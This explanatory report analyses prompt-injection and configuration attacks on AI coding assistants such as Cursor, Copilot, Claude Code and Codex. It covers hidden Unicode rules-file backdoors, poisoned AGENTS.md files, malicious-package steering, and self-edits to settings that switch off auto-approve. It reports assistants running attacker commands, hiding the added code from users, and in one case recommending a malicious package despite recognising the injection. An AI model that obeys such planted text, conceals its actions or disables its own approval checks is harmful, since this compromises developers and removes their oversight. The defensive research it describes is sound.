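# Hijacking coding assistants through repository files, configuration and extensions

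## How a coding assistant takes instructions and gets permission to act

AI coding assistants read and edit code at a developer's request, and most current ones can also run commands on the developer's computer. Each combines a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, with ordinary software that gives the model its input, carries out the actions it proposes and enforces permissions. That software may be a code editor, an editor extension or a command-line program. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude Code, calls this software the harness and says its functions include file access, permission checks and the loop that links one action to the next.

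*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides the history of these tools into three periods. Assistants completed lines of code from 2020, answered questions in a chat window from 2022, and since 2024 have worked through whole tasks, opening files and running programs. This last change increased the risk, because a developer can read and reject a bad suggestion, but a bad command may do damage before anyone reviews it.

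The main attacks of 2025 and 2026 involved five products. Cursor is a code editor built around an assistant. Its owner, SpaceX, had renamed it Grok Build by early December 2026, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026), but this report calls it Cursor because the incidents happened under that name. GitHub Copilot is the assistant of GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many projects keep their code, and it works inside several editors, including Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code). Amazon Q Developer is Amazon's assistant, which developers can add to their editor as an extension. Claude Code runs in the terminal and can also write documents and search files, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Codex is OpenAI's assistant, available as a command-line program among other forms.

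### From request to action

Suppose a developer opens a project and asks the assistant to fix a bug that a stranger has described on the project's public issue page. The surrounding software adds other material to this request before sending it to the model. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, a security researcher's account of Copilot, explains that VS Code adds relevant files from the open project, information about the user and the files in use, and a description of every tool the model may call. Codex's first prompt is similar. According to InfoQ's summary (2026), it contains general instructions (usually called the system prompt), a list of tools, and an input that includes the project's own instructions and details of the local machine.

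Those project instructions usually sit in a rules file, which the assistant loads automatically. Models keep no memory from one reply to the next, so a team writes down once which tests to run or which naming style to follow. Cursor's *Rules* explains that the editor puts the applicable rules at the start of the model's context, and advises teams to store them in the repository, the shared collection of a project's files, so that everyone on the project gets them. GitHub's Copilot documentation says that the chat window does not display the instructions from Copilot's equivalent files, although the list of references attached to a reply does. Anyone who can change a rules file can therefore add words to other people's requests, and those people may not notice.

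The model's text output may be a tool call, which is a structured message that names a tool and what to do with it. In the example, the first call would be to read the issue page. The surrounding software fetches the page, adds the stranger's words to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may then propose opening a file, changing a line or running the tests. A single request can go through many such rounds. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* adds that the model receives the earlier messages and tool calls along with each new message in a conversation. A hostile sentence from the issue page can therefore still be in the model's input several requests later.

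An approval check comes between an assistant's proposed action and its execution, and how much it checks depends on the tool and the settings. When GitHub's researcher examined Copilot in 2025, VS Code always asked before installing an extension but let the assistant read project files freely, because asking at every step would have worn the developer out. Auto-approve, a setting that lets the assistant act without asking, now has several levels. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a manual level, an assisted level at which a second language model judges each tool call, and a level that allows everything. In its direct integration with VS Code, Codex by default edits project files and runs routine local commands without asking, but it asks before using the internet or accessing anything outside the project.

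Even at the manual level, some commands run without the developer's approval. VS Code automatically runs common commands that it recognises as read-only, and Microsoft warns that this recognition is "not a security boundary" because a disguised command can evade it. When approval is required, Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they are responsible for reviewing the proposed code and commands before approving them.

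An action that passes the check normally runs with the developer's own privileges, so it can open the files the developer can open and use the passwords and access tokens stored on the machine. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns that a hijacked assistant running without isolation can expose any data on the workstation, and that stolen credentials can then give an attacker access to other systems.

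A sandbox, enforced by the operating system or a similar mechanism, restricts which files and network addresses a program can use. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* distinguishes approval, which determines whether an action may run without asking the user, from the sandbox, which determines what the action can access once it runs. The VS Code sandbox covers terminal commands and the programs they start, but not the assistant's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which the permission system controls. Turning the sandbox on does not by itself block outgoing network traffic.

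### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

In the example, the developer's request is an instruction and the issue page is material to work on. If the stranger has written a sentence on that page addressed to the assistant, the model may act on it. This is called prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user.

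GitHub's researcher found that VS Code sent the system prompt, the user's question and the tool's output in separate fields, but that the service behind Copilot combined them into a single text before the model processed them. The model receives that text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model does not distinguish internally between data and instructions: "there is only ever 'next token'".

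That title refers to an older flaw in websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database, and a site that pasted a visitor's input straight into a command could end up running that input as a command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the input goes in. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the same repair fails for language models because ordinary language lacks the grammar that lets a program tell code from data in SQL, and because training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy in this sense is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them.

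Labels might still work if models learned to follow them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages in different labels (user, tool output, the model's own reasoning and so on) and trained simple classifiers to detect the label's effect in the model's internal activity. They then labelled a whole conversation as user text. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, the wording outweighed the label. The classifiers gave passages written in the style of the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning and only 2 per cent of being user text.

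The confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an assistant leak data, the attack success rate (the share of test attacks in which the assistant did what the attacker wanted) rose from 2 per cent where the classifiers measured least confusion to 70 per cent where they measured most. In a related test, however, a plain injected command succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time on every model but one. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to familiarity with known attacks. If they are right, a low success rate for standard injections gives little assurance that a model will resist unfamiliar wording.

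*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that hijacking cannot be perfectly prevented in current architectures, which turn instructions and data into the same kind of internal representation with no enforced separation. The proof does not establish how often attacks succeed, and a well-trained model may refuse the great majority of them. But an attacker who can try repeatedly, or put one file in front of thousands of developers, needs only a few successes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), whose authors include researchers at Google and the University of California San Diego, concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce permissions outside it, much as an operating system restricts an ordinary program.

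### Files that the surrounding software executes

That advice relies on the surrounding software, which also acts on instructions in project files. VS Code stores the settings for how it handles a project in a folder inside that project, so every copy of the repository includes them. According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, some of these settings name a program for the editor to run. Task definitions in the same folder can run scripts.

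Assistants can also be configured to use MCP servers, which are programs that give them extra tools, such as access to a database or an issue tracker, through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. The assistant's software starts a local server by running a command from a configuration file, so whoever writes that command chooses which program starts on the developer's machine.

Extensions, the add-ons that give an editor new functions, have even wider powers. According to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, an extension in VS Code has the same permissions as the editor itself, so it can read and write files, make network requests, start other programs and change settings. Several coding assistants are themselves extensions.

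The main defence against hostile project files is workspace trust, a prompt that lets developers choose whether the contents of a folder they open may run code. VS Code now opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode that disables the assistant, tasks, debugging and certain settings until the developer marks the folder as trusted. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that MCP servers listed in a trusted project's configuration can start without a separate prompt, and advises people to inspect such files before trusting the project. A malicious extension can ignore restricted mode.

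### Attacks through the model and attacks through the software

A hostile file can therefore take over an assistant in two ways. In an attack through the model, the file contains written instructions. The surrounding software puts them into the prompt, the model follows them, and the software carries out the resulting tool call as it would any other. Hidden instructions in rules files work this way. In an attack through the surrounding software, the file contains settings or a command that the editor or assistant executes directly. The model isn't involved and may not even have started. For example, a flaw in Claude Code let project configuration run code before the trust question appeared.

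Some attacks chain the two. In the Copilot auto-approve flaw described in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, injected text led the model to edit the project's settings, which made the surrounding software stop asking for approval. Attackers could use Cursor's automatic starting of MCP servers as a similar second step. The wiper prompt in Amazon Q Developer was also text meant for a model, but it arrived inside an official release of the extension. That made it a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or files they get from a source they trust.

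Either route can lead to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run commands of their choice on the victim's machine. Either can also receive a CVE, the public identifier of a recorded software flaw (CVE-2025-53773 for the Copilot flaw), usually published with a severity score from 0 to 10. Because the results can be identical, the two routes are easily confused. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists both sorts of flaw and traces them all to the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in the model's input. That explanation fits poisoned rules files but not the Claude Code flaw, one of the paper's opening examples, which needed no prompt from the developer. Even perfect judgement by the model would not have removed that flaw. The trust question also has limits, since even a perfect one would not protect against hostile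 text in a folder that the developer has already chosen to trust.

Which defences count also depends on the threat model, which states who might attack, what they control, what they want and which defences are assumed to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assumes an attacker who controls web pages, documents, repository content or the output of tools and wants to misuse the assistant's access, for example to steal files. It also assumes that the operating system, the sandbox and the component that permits or refuses actions work correctly. This model fits an attacker who only writes text for the model to read. The assumption about the permission check fails if the check takes its settings from a file that the attacker can change. A hijacked extension running with the editor's full permissions may not go through the check at all.

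## Rules files and other project text that the assistant obeys

Developers write some rules files themselves and copy others from forums, project templates and public collections. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that one collection for Cursor had more than 33,000 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). A copied file puts a stranger's words into the prompt, where the model is supposed to obey them. Codex, Cursor and several other assistants share a rules-file format called AGENTS.md. Its specification does not separate documentation from privileged instructions, as Prompt Security's *When Your Repo Starts Talking* points out.

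### The Rules File Backdoor

In March 2025 the security company Pillar Security published an attack that exploits this sharing, which Karliner (2025) named the Rules File Backdoor in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*. The rules file in the demonstration appeared to contain only advice on good HTML practice, but it also contained text that a human reader could not see. When Pillar's researchers asked Cursor for a simple HTML page, it added a line that loaded a script from a site under the attacker's control, and its reply did not mention the line. Copilot did the same. Such a script runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page, so the attack could harm the finished site's users as well as the developer.

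Attackers can hide instructions in invisible characters from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character a computer can store. Some of these characters have ordinary uses. Zero-width joiners control how neighbouring letters or emoji combine, and bidirectional markers set the reading direction for languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. A block called Tags contains an invisible counterpart for each ordinary letter. An editor doesn't display these characters, but the surrounding software sends them to the model as stored, so the model can still read the sentence they spell. For example, invisible characters in the reference list of Karliner's article spell out a request to print emoji and add a joke about getting hacked.

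Pillar found that the hidden characters in a poisoned rules file also stayed invisible on the GitHub page where a project's maintainers review pull requests, which are proposed changes to the project. A careful maintainer could therefore read every visible word of the file and approve it.

Hidden instructions can still fail because the model may have learned to refuse requests that look harmful, so the attackers added a false justification. According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, the hidden text claimed that the script was necessary to secure the project and that company policy required it.

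The hidden text also contained an instruction not to mention the script. Karliner writes that the attack leaves no trace in the chat history or the coding logs. However, the extra line is visible in the page's code. The instruction therefore hides the script only from developers who rely on the assistant's summary and skip the code, which is easier to do when the assistant has changed twenty files than when it has written one short page.

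Deleting the line from the finished page would not end the attack, because the assistant loads the rules file again in every team member's next session. The hidden instructions also often survive when someone forks the project (makes their own copy to develop separately), and cleaning the original does not remove them from existing copies.

Attackers can also add malicious instructions to a rules file that was originally harmless. In 2026 NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, used a compromised dependency (an outside package that a project relies on) to plant instructions for Codex in AGENTS.md. NVIDIA acknowledges that an attacker who controls a dependency can already run some code on the machine, but the planted instructions also let them influence what the assistant does next.

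GitHub and Cursor both told Pillar that the risk was the user's responsibility, but on 1 May 2025 GitHub began to display a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning is a sensible defence against invisible instructions, but it doesn't reach developers who copy rules from a forum straight into an editor, and it doesn't detect hostile instructions written in visible text. Pillar had shown that the attack could work but had not measured how often. The larger studies that followed did not include invisible characters.

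### How often assistants ran the attacker's commands

Liu and colleagues built a testing system called AIShellJack to measure how often a poisoned rules file leads an assistant to run a command for the attacker. They adapted 314 payloads (pieces of hostile text) from a public library of small tests that security teams run against their own defences. The payloads covered 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of what real intruders do. The researchers removed words such as "adversary" and "exfiltration" from the descriptions, then added each payload to a real rules file, using fixed wording that presented the action as a required first step for debugging. They then asked the assistant to reorganise an open-source project according to the rules.

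The tests covered two editors, Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102. Both ran with Claude 4 Sonnet and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Cursor also ran in its Auto mode, which chooses the model. Auto-approve was on throughout, with no list of forbidden commands. Each of the 2,826 tests ran once, with a three-minute limit.

The headline range of 41 to 84 per cent combines two comparisons. The first varied the assistant and model on a single TypeScript project. Attacks succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time against Cursor in Auto mode, 69.1 per cent against Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet, and either 73.9 or 76.8 per cent against Cursor with Gemini 2.5 Pro (the paper gives both figures). The rates for Copilot were lower, at 52.2 per cent with Claude and 41.1 per cent with Gemini. The second comparison kept Cursor in Auto mode and varied the project, and the success rate ranged from 66.9 to 84.1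 per cent across five projects in different languages.

These figures count partly completed attacks as successes. When two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand, they agreed with the automatic scoring in 99.1 per cent of cases and found that the assistant had completed the whole action in 89.6 per cent of the successful attacks. Success rates also varied with the kind of action. In Cursor's Auto mode, payloads that gathered information about the machine succeeded 91 per cent of the time, those that sought passwords and keys 68 per cent, and those that sent data out 56 per cent, though there were only nine payloads in this last group.

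A smaller experiment with 20 payloads tested which wording made the attacks succeed. Between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded whatever the developer asked for, but the framing of the payload mattered much more. When the step was described as compulsory and no excuse was given, 17 of the 20 attacks succeeded, while none succeeded with the debugging excuse alone. The justification therefore added nothing in this setting. All 20 payloads came from one category and ran only on Cursor's Auto mode, so the result doesn't show that Pillar's appeal to company policy was unnecessary. The score of zero also suggests that the scoring did not mistake ordinary development commands for attacks.

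With auto-approve off, the assistant would have to ask the developer before running most of these commands. Liu and colleagues tried to get around this by instructing the assistant to write the hostile command into the project's source code and then run the file. In 277 of 314 attempts, the resulting program contained the attacker's material. Even if the developer refused to let the assistant run the file, the command would execute the next time the developer started the program. The researchers did not test how many developers would notice the command first.

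### Rules that steer the assistant to a malicious package

Choosing a package is less conspicuous than running a strange command, because almost every program relies on ready-made packages, which developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python. In October 2026, Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested whether a rules file could make an assistant replace a well-known package with one that the attacker had published, in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*. The term "package hallucination" refers to language models' tendency to invent packages that do not exist, but in this attack the attacker chooses the name and publishes a real package under it.

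The researchers made ten substitute packages that worked like the originals and printed a harmless message when used. They kept the packages on a private copy of the registry so that nobody outside the study could install one by accident. All the assistants ran with confirmations switched off.

A plain request to use the substitute tends to have little effect in a long prompt, so Wang and colleagues wrote a program, PackHallu, to search for better wording. It starts from a one-sentence request. A language model analyzes why the sentence might fail, proposes a strategy and writes three new versions. A stand-in for the victim's assistant then attempts ten programming tasks with each version in its rules file. PackHallu scores each version by how often the substitute's name appears in the stand-in's reasoning and actions, because the finished code alone would not show partial progress. The five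 best versions go into the next round, and after 20 rounds the program keeps the highest scorer. A full search took 24 to 30 hours on at most two graphics cards, so a criminal with a modest budget could run one.

The main tests used OpenHands, an open-source assistant, with five open models. The assistants imported the substitute in 79 per cent of the tasks where they would normally have imported the genuine package. In 68 per cent, the finished code also ran and triggered the harmless message. With a standard hand-written injection, the import rate was 15 per cent. Widely used packages were harder to replace, possibly because models have seen more examples of their correct use.

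The researchers tuned the attacks behind these averages on the same assistant and model they then attacked. A real attacker would seldom know which assistant the victim uses, so the results for unfamiliar targets are more informative. Wording tuned only on OpenHands with the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B worked on Cursor in 69 to 98 per cent of tasks, depending on the package, and on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 31 to 59 per cent.

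Most of the tasks asked for a single new file. When Wang and colleagues tested 43 tasks that involved changing several files in an existing project, the rate fell to 19 per cent. They attribute the drop to the extra code in the prompt, which makes the injected text a smaller share of what the model reads. Much professional programming involves changing existing projects, so 19 per cent may be closer to the everyday risk than 79 per cent, although 43 tasks are too few to be sure.

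The researchers also examined Claude Code's behaviour in 87 tasks that called for NumPy, a package for numerical work. The attack succeeded in 27. In 22 of those, Claude Code cited the rules file as its reason for using the substitute. In three, it recognised the injection and complied anyway. In one of these three, Claude Code identified the attack in its reasoning and planned to warn the user, but then told the user in its final message to install the malicious package.

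The attack failed in 60 of the 87 tasks. Claude Code refused out of suspicion in 16 of these and ignored the instruction without comment in 11. In the other 33, it began by using the substitute and went back to NumPy only after the program failed because the substitute was not installed. Together with the 27 successful attacks, this means it accepted the attacker's package at first in 60 tasks, about 69 per cent. If the substitute had already been installed, the success rate might have been much higher than the 31 per cent recorded.

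Current detectors are poor at finding injections in rules files, which limits the value of scanning the files before use. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on 100 ordinary rules files and 100 poisoned ones. One detector missed every poisoned file, and two missed nearly half. PromptArmor, which asks a language model to judge the text, had the lowest miss rate, at 20 per cent, but it also wrongly flagged 34 per cent of the ordinary files. Rules files pose a particular difficulty because they consist almost entirely of commands addressed to an AI, which would be suspicious in a web page or an invoice.

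### Whether newer models do better

Wang and colleagues tested 12 models, all running in OpenHands, and found that those that solved more of the programming tasks also tended to obey the attacker's poisoned rules file more often. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B imported the substitute in 23 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the package. For the much larger Qwen3-Instruct-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate was at least 89 per cent on every package. The researchers' explanation is that stronger models follow instructions more faithfully, including the ones in rules files. A weak model may forget what the attacker asked for.

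The pattern has exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of the newest models in the test, imported the substitute for NumPy in 39 per cent of cases but the substitute for pandas, a package for handling tables, in 98 per cent. Claude Code was the most resistant assistant tested, but it differed from the others in both its model and its surrounding software, so the result cannot show whether the model or the software made it more resistant. The software clearly has some effect, because the rate varied a good deal between assistants when the model was held constant. That variation had almost no relation to how well each assistant programmed.

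The 2025 and 2026 studies do not reveal a trend either, because one tested whether assistants ran a forbidden command and the other whether they imported the wrong package, and only the later attackers tuned their wording. Newer models were still open to attack. In 2026 the AI Now Institute built a working exploit against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and against Codex with GPT-5.5. The exploit worked while the assistants were searching for security flaws, but it does not show how often such attacks succeed.

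### A repository with no malicious code

In all the attacks described so far, the text asked for something the developer had not requested. A demonstration from 0DIN, Mozilla's programme that rewards people for finding security flaws in AI systems, is harder to classify. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) imagines a developer who gives Claude Code a link to an unfamiliar project and asks it to get the project running. Claude Code reads the setup notes, installs what they list and tries the program, which stops with an error message naming a setup command. Claude Code runs that command, which starts a script that fetches a value from the internet and executes it. The attacker then has a remote connection to the machine and can run commands as the developer. The developer sees two lines of routine progress messages.

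Hall and Engelbrecht emphasise that the repository contains no malicious code, since the harmful command arrives only when the script runs. They conclude that no scanner would ever catch it. That seems too strong, because the script executes whatever a stranger's server sends back, and a reviewer or scanner could flag that without knowing what the server will send.

They also call the attack indirect prompt injection, meaning injection through material the assistant reads rather than through the chat window. The demonstration's setup notes and error message were in plain view, but the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents, incorrectly describes the repository as containing hidden prompts.

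This was arguably an injection, because a stranger wrote the notes and the error message, and Claude Code acted on both as though the developer had vouched for them. The argument against is that nobody diverted Claude Code from its task, since the developer had asked for a working project and running a project's setup command is the normal way to get it working.

If Pillar's poisoned rules file were clearly marked as coming from an outsider, a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would leave out the extra script, because the developer had asked only for a web page. The same model could treat the setup notes in 0DIN's repository as information about how the project starts and still run the command, because the developer's own request seems to require it. The 0DIN attack is therefore at most a borderline injection. It is closer to a conventional booby-trapped program, and a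 developer who followed the setup notes by hand would also have been compromised.

The assistant still makes matters worse because it can go from the error to the suggested fix without anyone opening the script. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore want assistants to show what a setup command will run, including any script it calls and anything that script downloads. They carried out the attack as research, on a project they had built for it, and report no victims or success rate.

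### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that its product had stopped a coding assistant on a customer's computer from installing a package already known to be malicious. The instruction came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where someone had started the assistant. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, with the order to install the package near the end. Nobody could establish how the file had got there.

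Forever Security suggests that an attacker could deliver a rules file through a web page. A page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, with a name and contents set by the page. Operating systems block downloaded programs until the user approves them, but they let text files through because text was never able to do anything. An assistant started in that folder would then load the file as its project instructions. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the company's demonstration page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though they displayed a download notice, while Brave asked first.

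This is an injection by any reasonable definition, because the text came from an unknown source, asked for something the user had not requested, and reached the model as though it carried the user's authority. The surrounding software contributed to the model's error by presenting the file as a source of instructions, based on its name and folder.

Forever Security argues from this that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an assistant that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. But that design assumes that whoever controls a folder also chose its contents, which is often false for Downloads. An assistant could refuse to load instruction files from that folder, or ask before obeying one for the first time, much as operating systems already do with downloaded programs.

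The file on the customer's machine was apparently part of a real attack, which failed because the monitoring product blocked the installation before any code ran. The delivery by web page was a reconstruction, and no evidence links it to this customer. It is also unclear what the package would have done if it had been installed. David notes that the campaign behind it delivered malware to Windows computers, but the planted file used a launcher that exists only on Apple's macOS.

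Forever Security measured the success rates in its own laboratory. It ran the customer's file unchanged on Codex in an isolated virtual machine, and according to David it worked in more than 90 per cent of attempts. Most of those attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator; the real package ran once. For Claude Code the company wrote a different file, designed to leak a login token, which succeeded about half the time, so the two figures do not compare the same attack on both products. Shortly before the report, Claude Code became easier to reach with the kind of file used on Codex. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), since September it has read AGENTS.md whenever its own CLAUDE.md is absent.

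The evidence that this puts many people at risk is thinner. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding assistant inside the Downloads folder. Those customers include whole companies, so the figure could reflect only a handful of employees at each. David and KIberblick also note that nobody has independently checked the company's numbers. One planted file on one machine shows that somebody has tried the method, but it is weak evidence of how many others have.

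The customer could not have undone a successful attack by moving the assistant to a safer folder, because the planted file also contained instructions to add an entry to Codex's own settings, which apply to every folder on the machine.

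## Assistants that can rewrite their own settings

The planted AGENTS.md file included an instruction to edit Codex's own settings. In 2025 researchers found several assistants that would make this kind of change without asking for approval. The flaw comes from combining two design decisions that are each reasonable alone. Makers let an assistant write files in the project without approval, because writing files is most of its job. The surrounding software also reads some of its own settings from the project, including which actions need approval and which programs to start. An attacker who can get text in front of the model can therefore change the rules meant to contain it, and a prompt injection that could otherwise only damage some code can lead to arbitrary code execution.

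Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, found the flaw in two of the eight assistants they examined. They intercepted the messages between the assistants and their models and studied the assistants' code where available. They did not name the products because the makers were still dealing with the reports. One assistant could overwrite its own approval setting, which was kept in the project's configuration files. Another could overwrite the file that lists a project's MCP servers, so an attacker's command would run when the assistant started the server.

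Code editors have workspace trust because their makers have long known that a malicious project is dangerous. An attacker who can only post a comment or a web page is much weaker than one who controls the whole project, but Lee and colleagues point out that the weaker attacker gains the same powers once an assistant will edit configuration files. Workspace trust gives little protection here, because the developer decided whether to trust the folder before the assistant changed it.

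### The Copilot auto-approve flaw

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, noticed that Copilot could create and change project files in VS Code without approval, saving each edit to disk immediately. He then looked for a setting in the project folder that would make this dangerous, and found the one that turns on auto-approve. The setting was experimental, but the ordinary version of VS Code included it. Turning it on removed every confirmation, including those for terminal commands and web browsing.

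The attack starts with malicious instructions in something Copilot reads, such as a source file, a web page, a GitHub issue or a tool's reply. When the developer asks an ordinary question about that material, the model follows the instructions. It turns on auto-approve in the project's settings file, creating the file if necessary, and VS Code applies the change immediately. The model then requests a terminal command, which runs without asking the developer for approval.

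In Rehberger's demonstration, the command opened the calculator. The method worked on Windows, macOS and Linux, and the text could specify a different command for each. Rehberger also used it to make a test machine download malware and connect to a server that could control it remotely.

Liu and colleagues write that developers frequently let their assistants run commands without confirmation. An attacker would not have needed to edit those developers' settings. The flaw mattered most to people who had kept confirmations on, because it removed a protection they relied on.

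The first failure was that the model followed instructions in a stranger's text. Better training could have made that rarer, but a confirmation prompt before the settings edit would have given the developer a chance to stop the attack even then. VS Code was designed on the assumption that any change to a project's settings came from the developer, which no longer held once the assistant could change them too.

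### Who found it and how Microsoft responded

Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025. The security company Persistent Security also reported it in June, and the researcher Ari Marzouk found it independently. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) credits all three.

Persistent Security's *Part III* describes an otherwise harmless project with hostile instructions in its README file. Asking Copilot to review the code was enough to trigger the attack. It worked with models including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini, and it still worked when the researchers translated the instructions into other languages. The researchers demonstrated the attack but gave no success rate. The company reports that GitLab's assistant, Duo, was also vulnerable, and that GitLab fixed the problem before opening its Duo Agent Platform to the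 public.

Microsoft reproduced the attack and asked Rehberger further questions. A few weeks later it told him that it was already tracking the issue and would fix it by August. Microsoft's own staff may have found the flaw first, or the company could equally have been tracking a report from Persistent Security, which arrived in the same month as Rehberger's. MITRE's record of the same name (2025) in the public CVE list shows that Microsoft reserved the number CVE-2025-53773 on 9 July, but that date does not establish which explanation is right.

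Microsoft released the fix on 12 August 2025. Maloyan and Namiot write that the fix requires an explicit user action to turn on auto-approve, and that nobody had treated the setting as sensitive before the disclosure.

Microsoft gives the flaw a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and rates it "Important". At publication, it knew of no attacks using the flaw and considered them less likely. It lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, in 17.14 versions before 17.14.12. Rehberger and Persistent Security both demonstrated the attack in VS Code, which is a separate program, so a company that checked the official record only for VS Code would have missed the flaw.

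Copilot has had several similar flaws, so their CVE numbers are easy to confuse. The auto-approve flaw is CVE-2025-53773. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists it separately from CVE-2025-55319, a flaw through which malicious GitHub issues could make Copilot leak access tokens, change configuration and run code. Liu and colleagues cite a third flaw, CVE-2025-62222, when they discuss known Copilot flaws.

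### Hidden text and the possibility of a worm

Rehberger also built a version of the attack with instructions written in invisible characters. It worked several times but was much less reliable than plain text. Models often refused to follow the instructions, and VS Code usually marks files that contain such characters. An attacker has simpler ways to hide text. Persistent Security's simplified example puts the instructions in a README comment, which GitHub leaves out of the formatted page.

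Rehberger and Persistent Security both warn that the attack could spread by itself. Rehberger describes ordinary malware that, once running on the developer's machine, adds the hostile text to other projects there and uploads the changes. Other developers then download the infected files and ask their own assistants about them. In Persistent Security's method, the hostile text includes an instruction to copy it into every file the assistant later edits, so no separate malware is needed. The company filmed an injection spreading to a main project from a submodule (a project included inside another), but had not yet published its full demonstration of self-copying prompts.

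The Copilot attack needed a developer to open the infected project and use the assistant. Persistent Security compares the danger to Melissa, Code Red and SQL Slammer, three famous outbreaks of self-spreading software. Melissa is the closer comparison, because it spread when people opened an infected document. Comparing the attack to the other two goes too far, since they infected computers over the network without anyone doing anything. According to MITRE's record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA judged on 13 August that the flaw gave an attacker total control but that attackers could not automate its use. A worm was plausible, but neither report describes one spreading among real projects.

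### CurXecute

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found a similar flaw in Cursor and named it CurXecute. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes an attack that starts in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The developer has connected Cursor to Slack through an MCP server, and the attacker posts a message in a public channel. When the developer asks Cursor to summarise recent messages, the server fetches the attacker's message with the others. That message causes the model to add an entry to the file that lists Cursor's MCP servers, with a start command the attacker chose.

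Cursor presented the edit as a suggestion for the developer to accept or reject, but it had already saved the edit to disk. It also started any newly listed server immediately, without confirmation, so the command ran before the developer could reject the edit. In Abu's demonstration, the command only created an empty file.

The Copilot attack needed one action to turn off approval and another to run a command. CurXecute needed only the settings edit, because Cursor ran the command itself. Any MCP server that brings in outside text could have delivered the CurXecute attack, including one connected to an issue tracker or a customer support inbox.

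Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor merged a fix the next day. The fix reached users in version 1.3, released on 29 July according to The Hacker News (August 2025).

### Two accounts of the same flaw

Cursor's explanation differs from Aim's. According to Cursor's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the assistant could write most files in the project without approval. It needed approval to edit an existing dotfile (a file whose name begins with a dot, usually used for settings), but not to create a new one. An attacker could therefore succeed if the project had no MCP configuration file yet, because the assistant could create one without approval.

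The advisory refers to a configuration file inside the project, while Abu refers to one in the developer's home folder, where it applies to every project. The difference affects who was at risk, because Cursor says a project that already had the file was safe from an unapproved edit. In Aim's demonstration, the developer had already added Slack through Cursor's own menus, so the home-folder file presumably existed before the attack.

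Both accounts can be true if Cursor had two faults. The missing approval for new files would explain the attack inside a project. Aim's attack would work if Cursor asked for approval of an edit only after saving it, or if the rule for dotfiles did not cover the home folder. SecurityWeek quotes the advisory as referring more broadly to writing MCP files "on the host", which is consistent with Aim's version. But the advisory explains only the missing approval for new files and does not confirm Aim's claim that a rejected edit had already taken effect.

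The sources also disagree about which version fixed the flaw. Abu says 1.3, but the official record lists every version below 1.3.9 as vulnerable. AhnLab's *Cursor Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-54135)* lists 1.2.1 and earlier as affected and 1.3.9 as fixed, but does not cover the versions in between. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* gives "1.21", evidently a misprint for 1.2.1, in a table that also covers MCPoison, a separate flaw in how Cursor handled changes to approved MCP servers. Cursor may have completed the fix during the 1.3 series, or 1.3.9 may simply be the full number of the release. Without an explanation from Cursor, it is safest to assume that every version before 1.3.9 was vulnerable.

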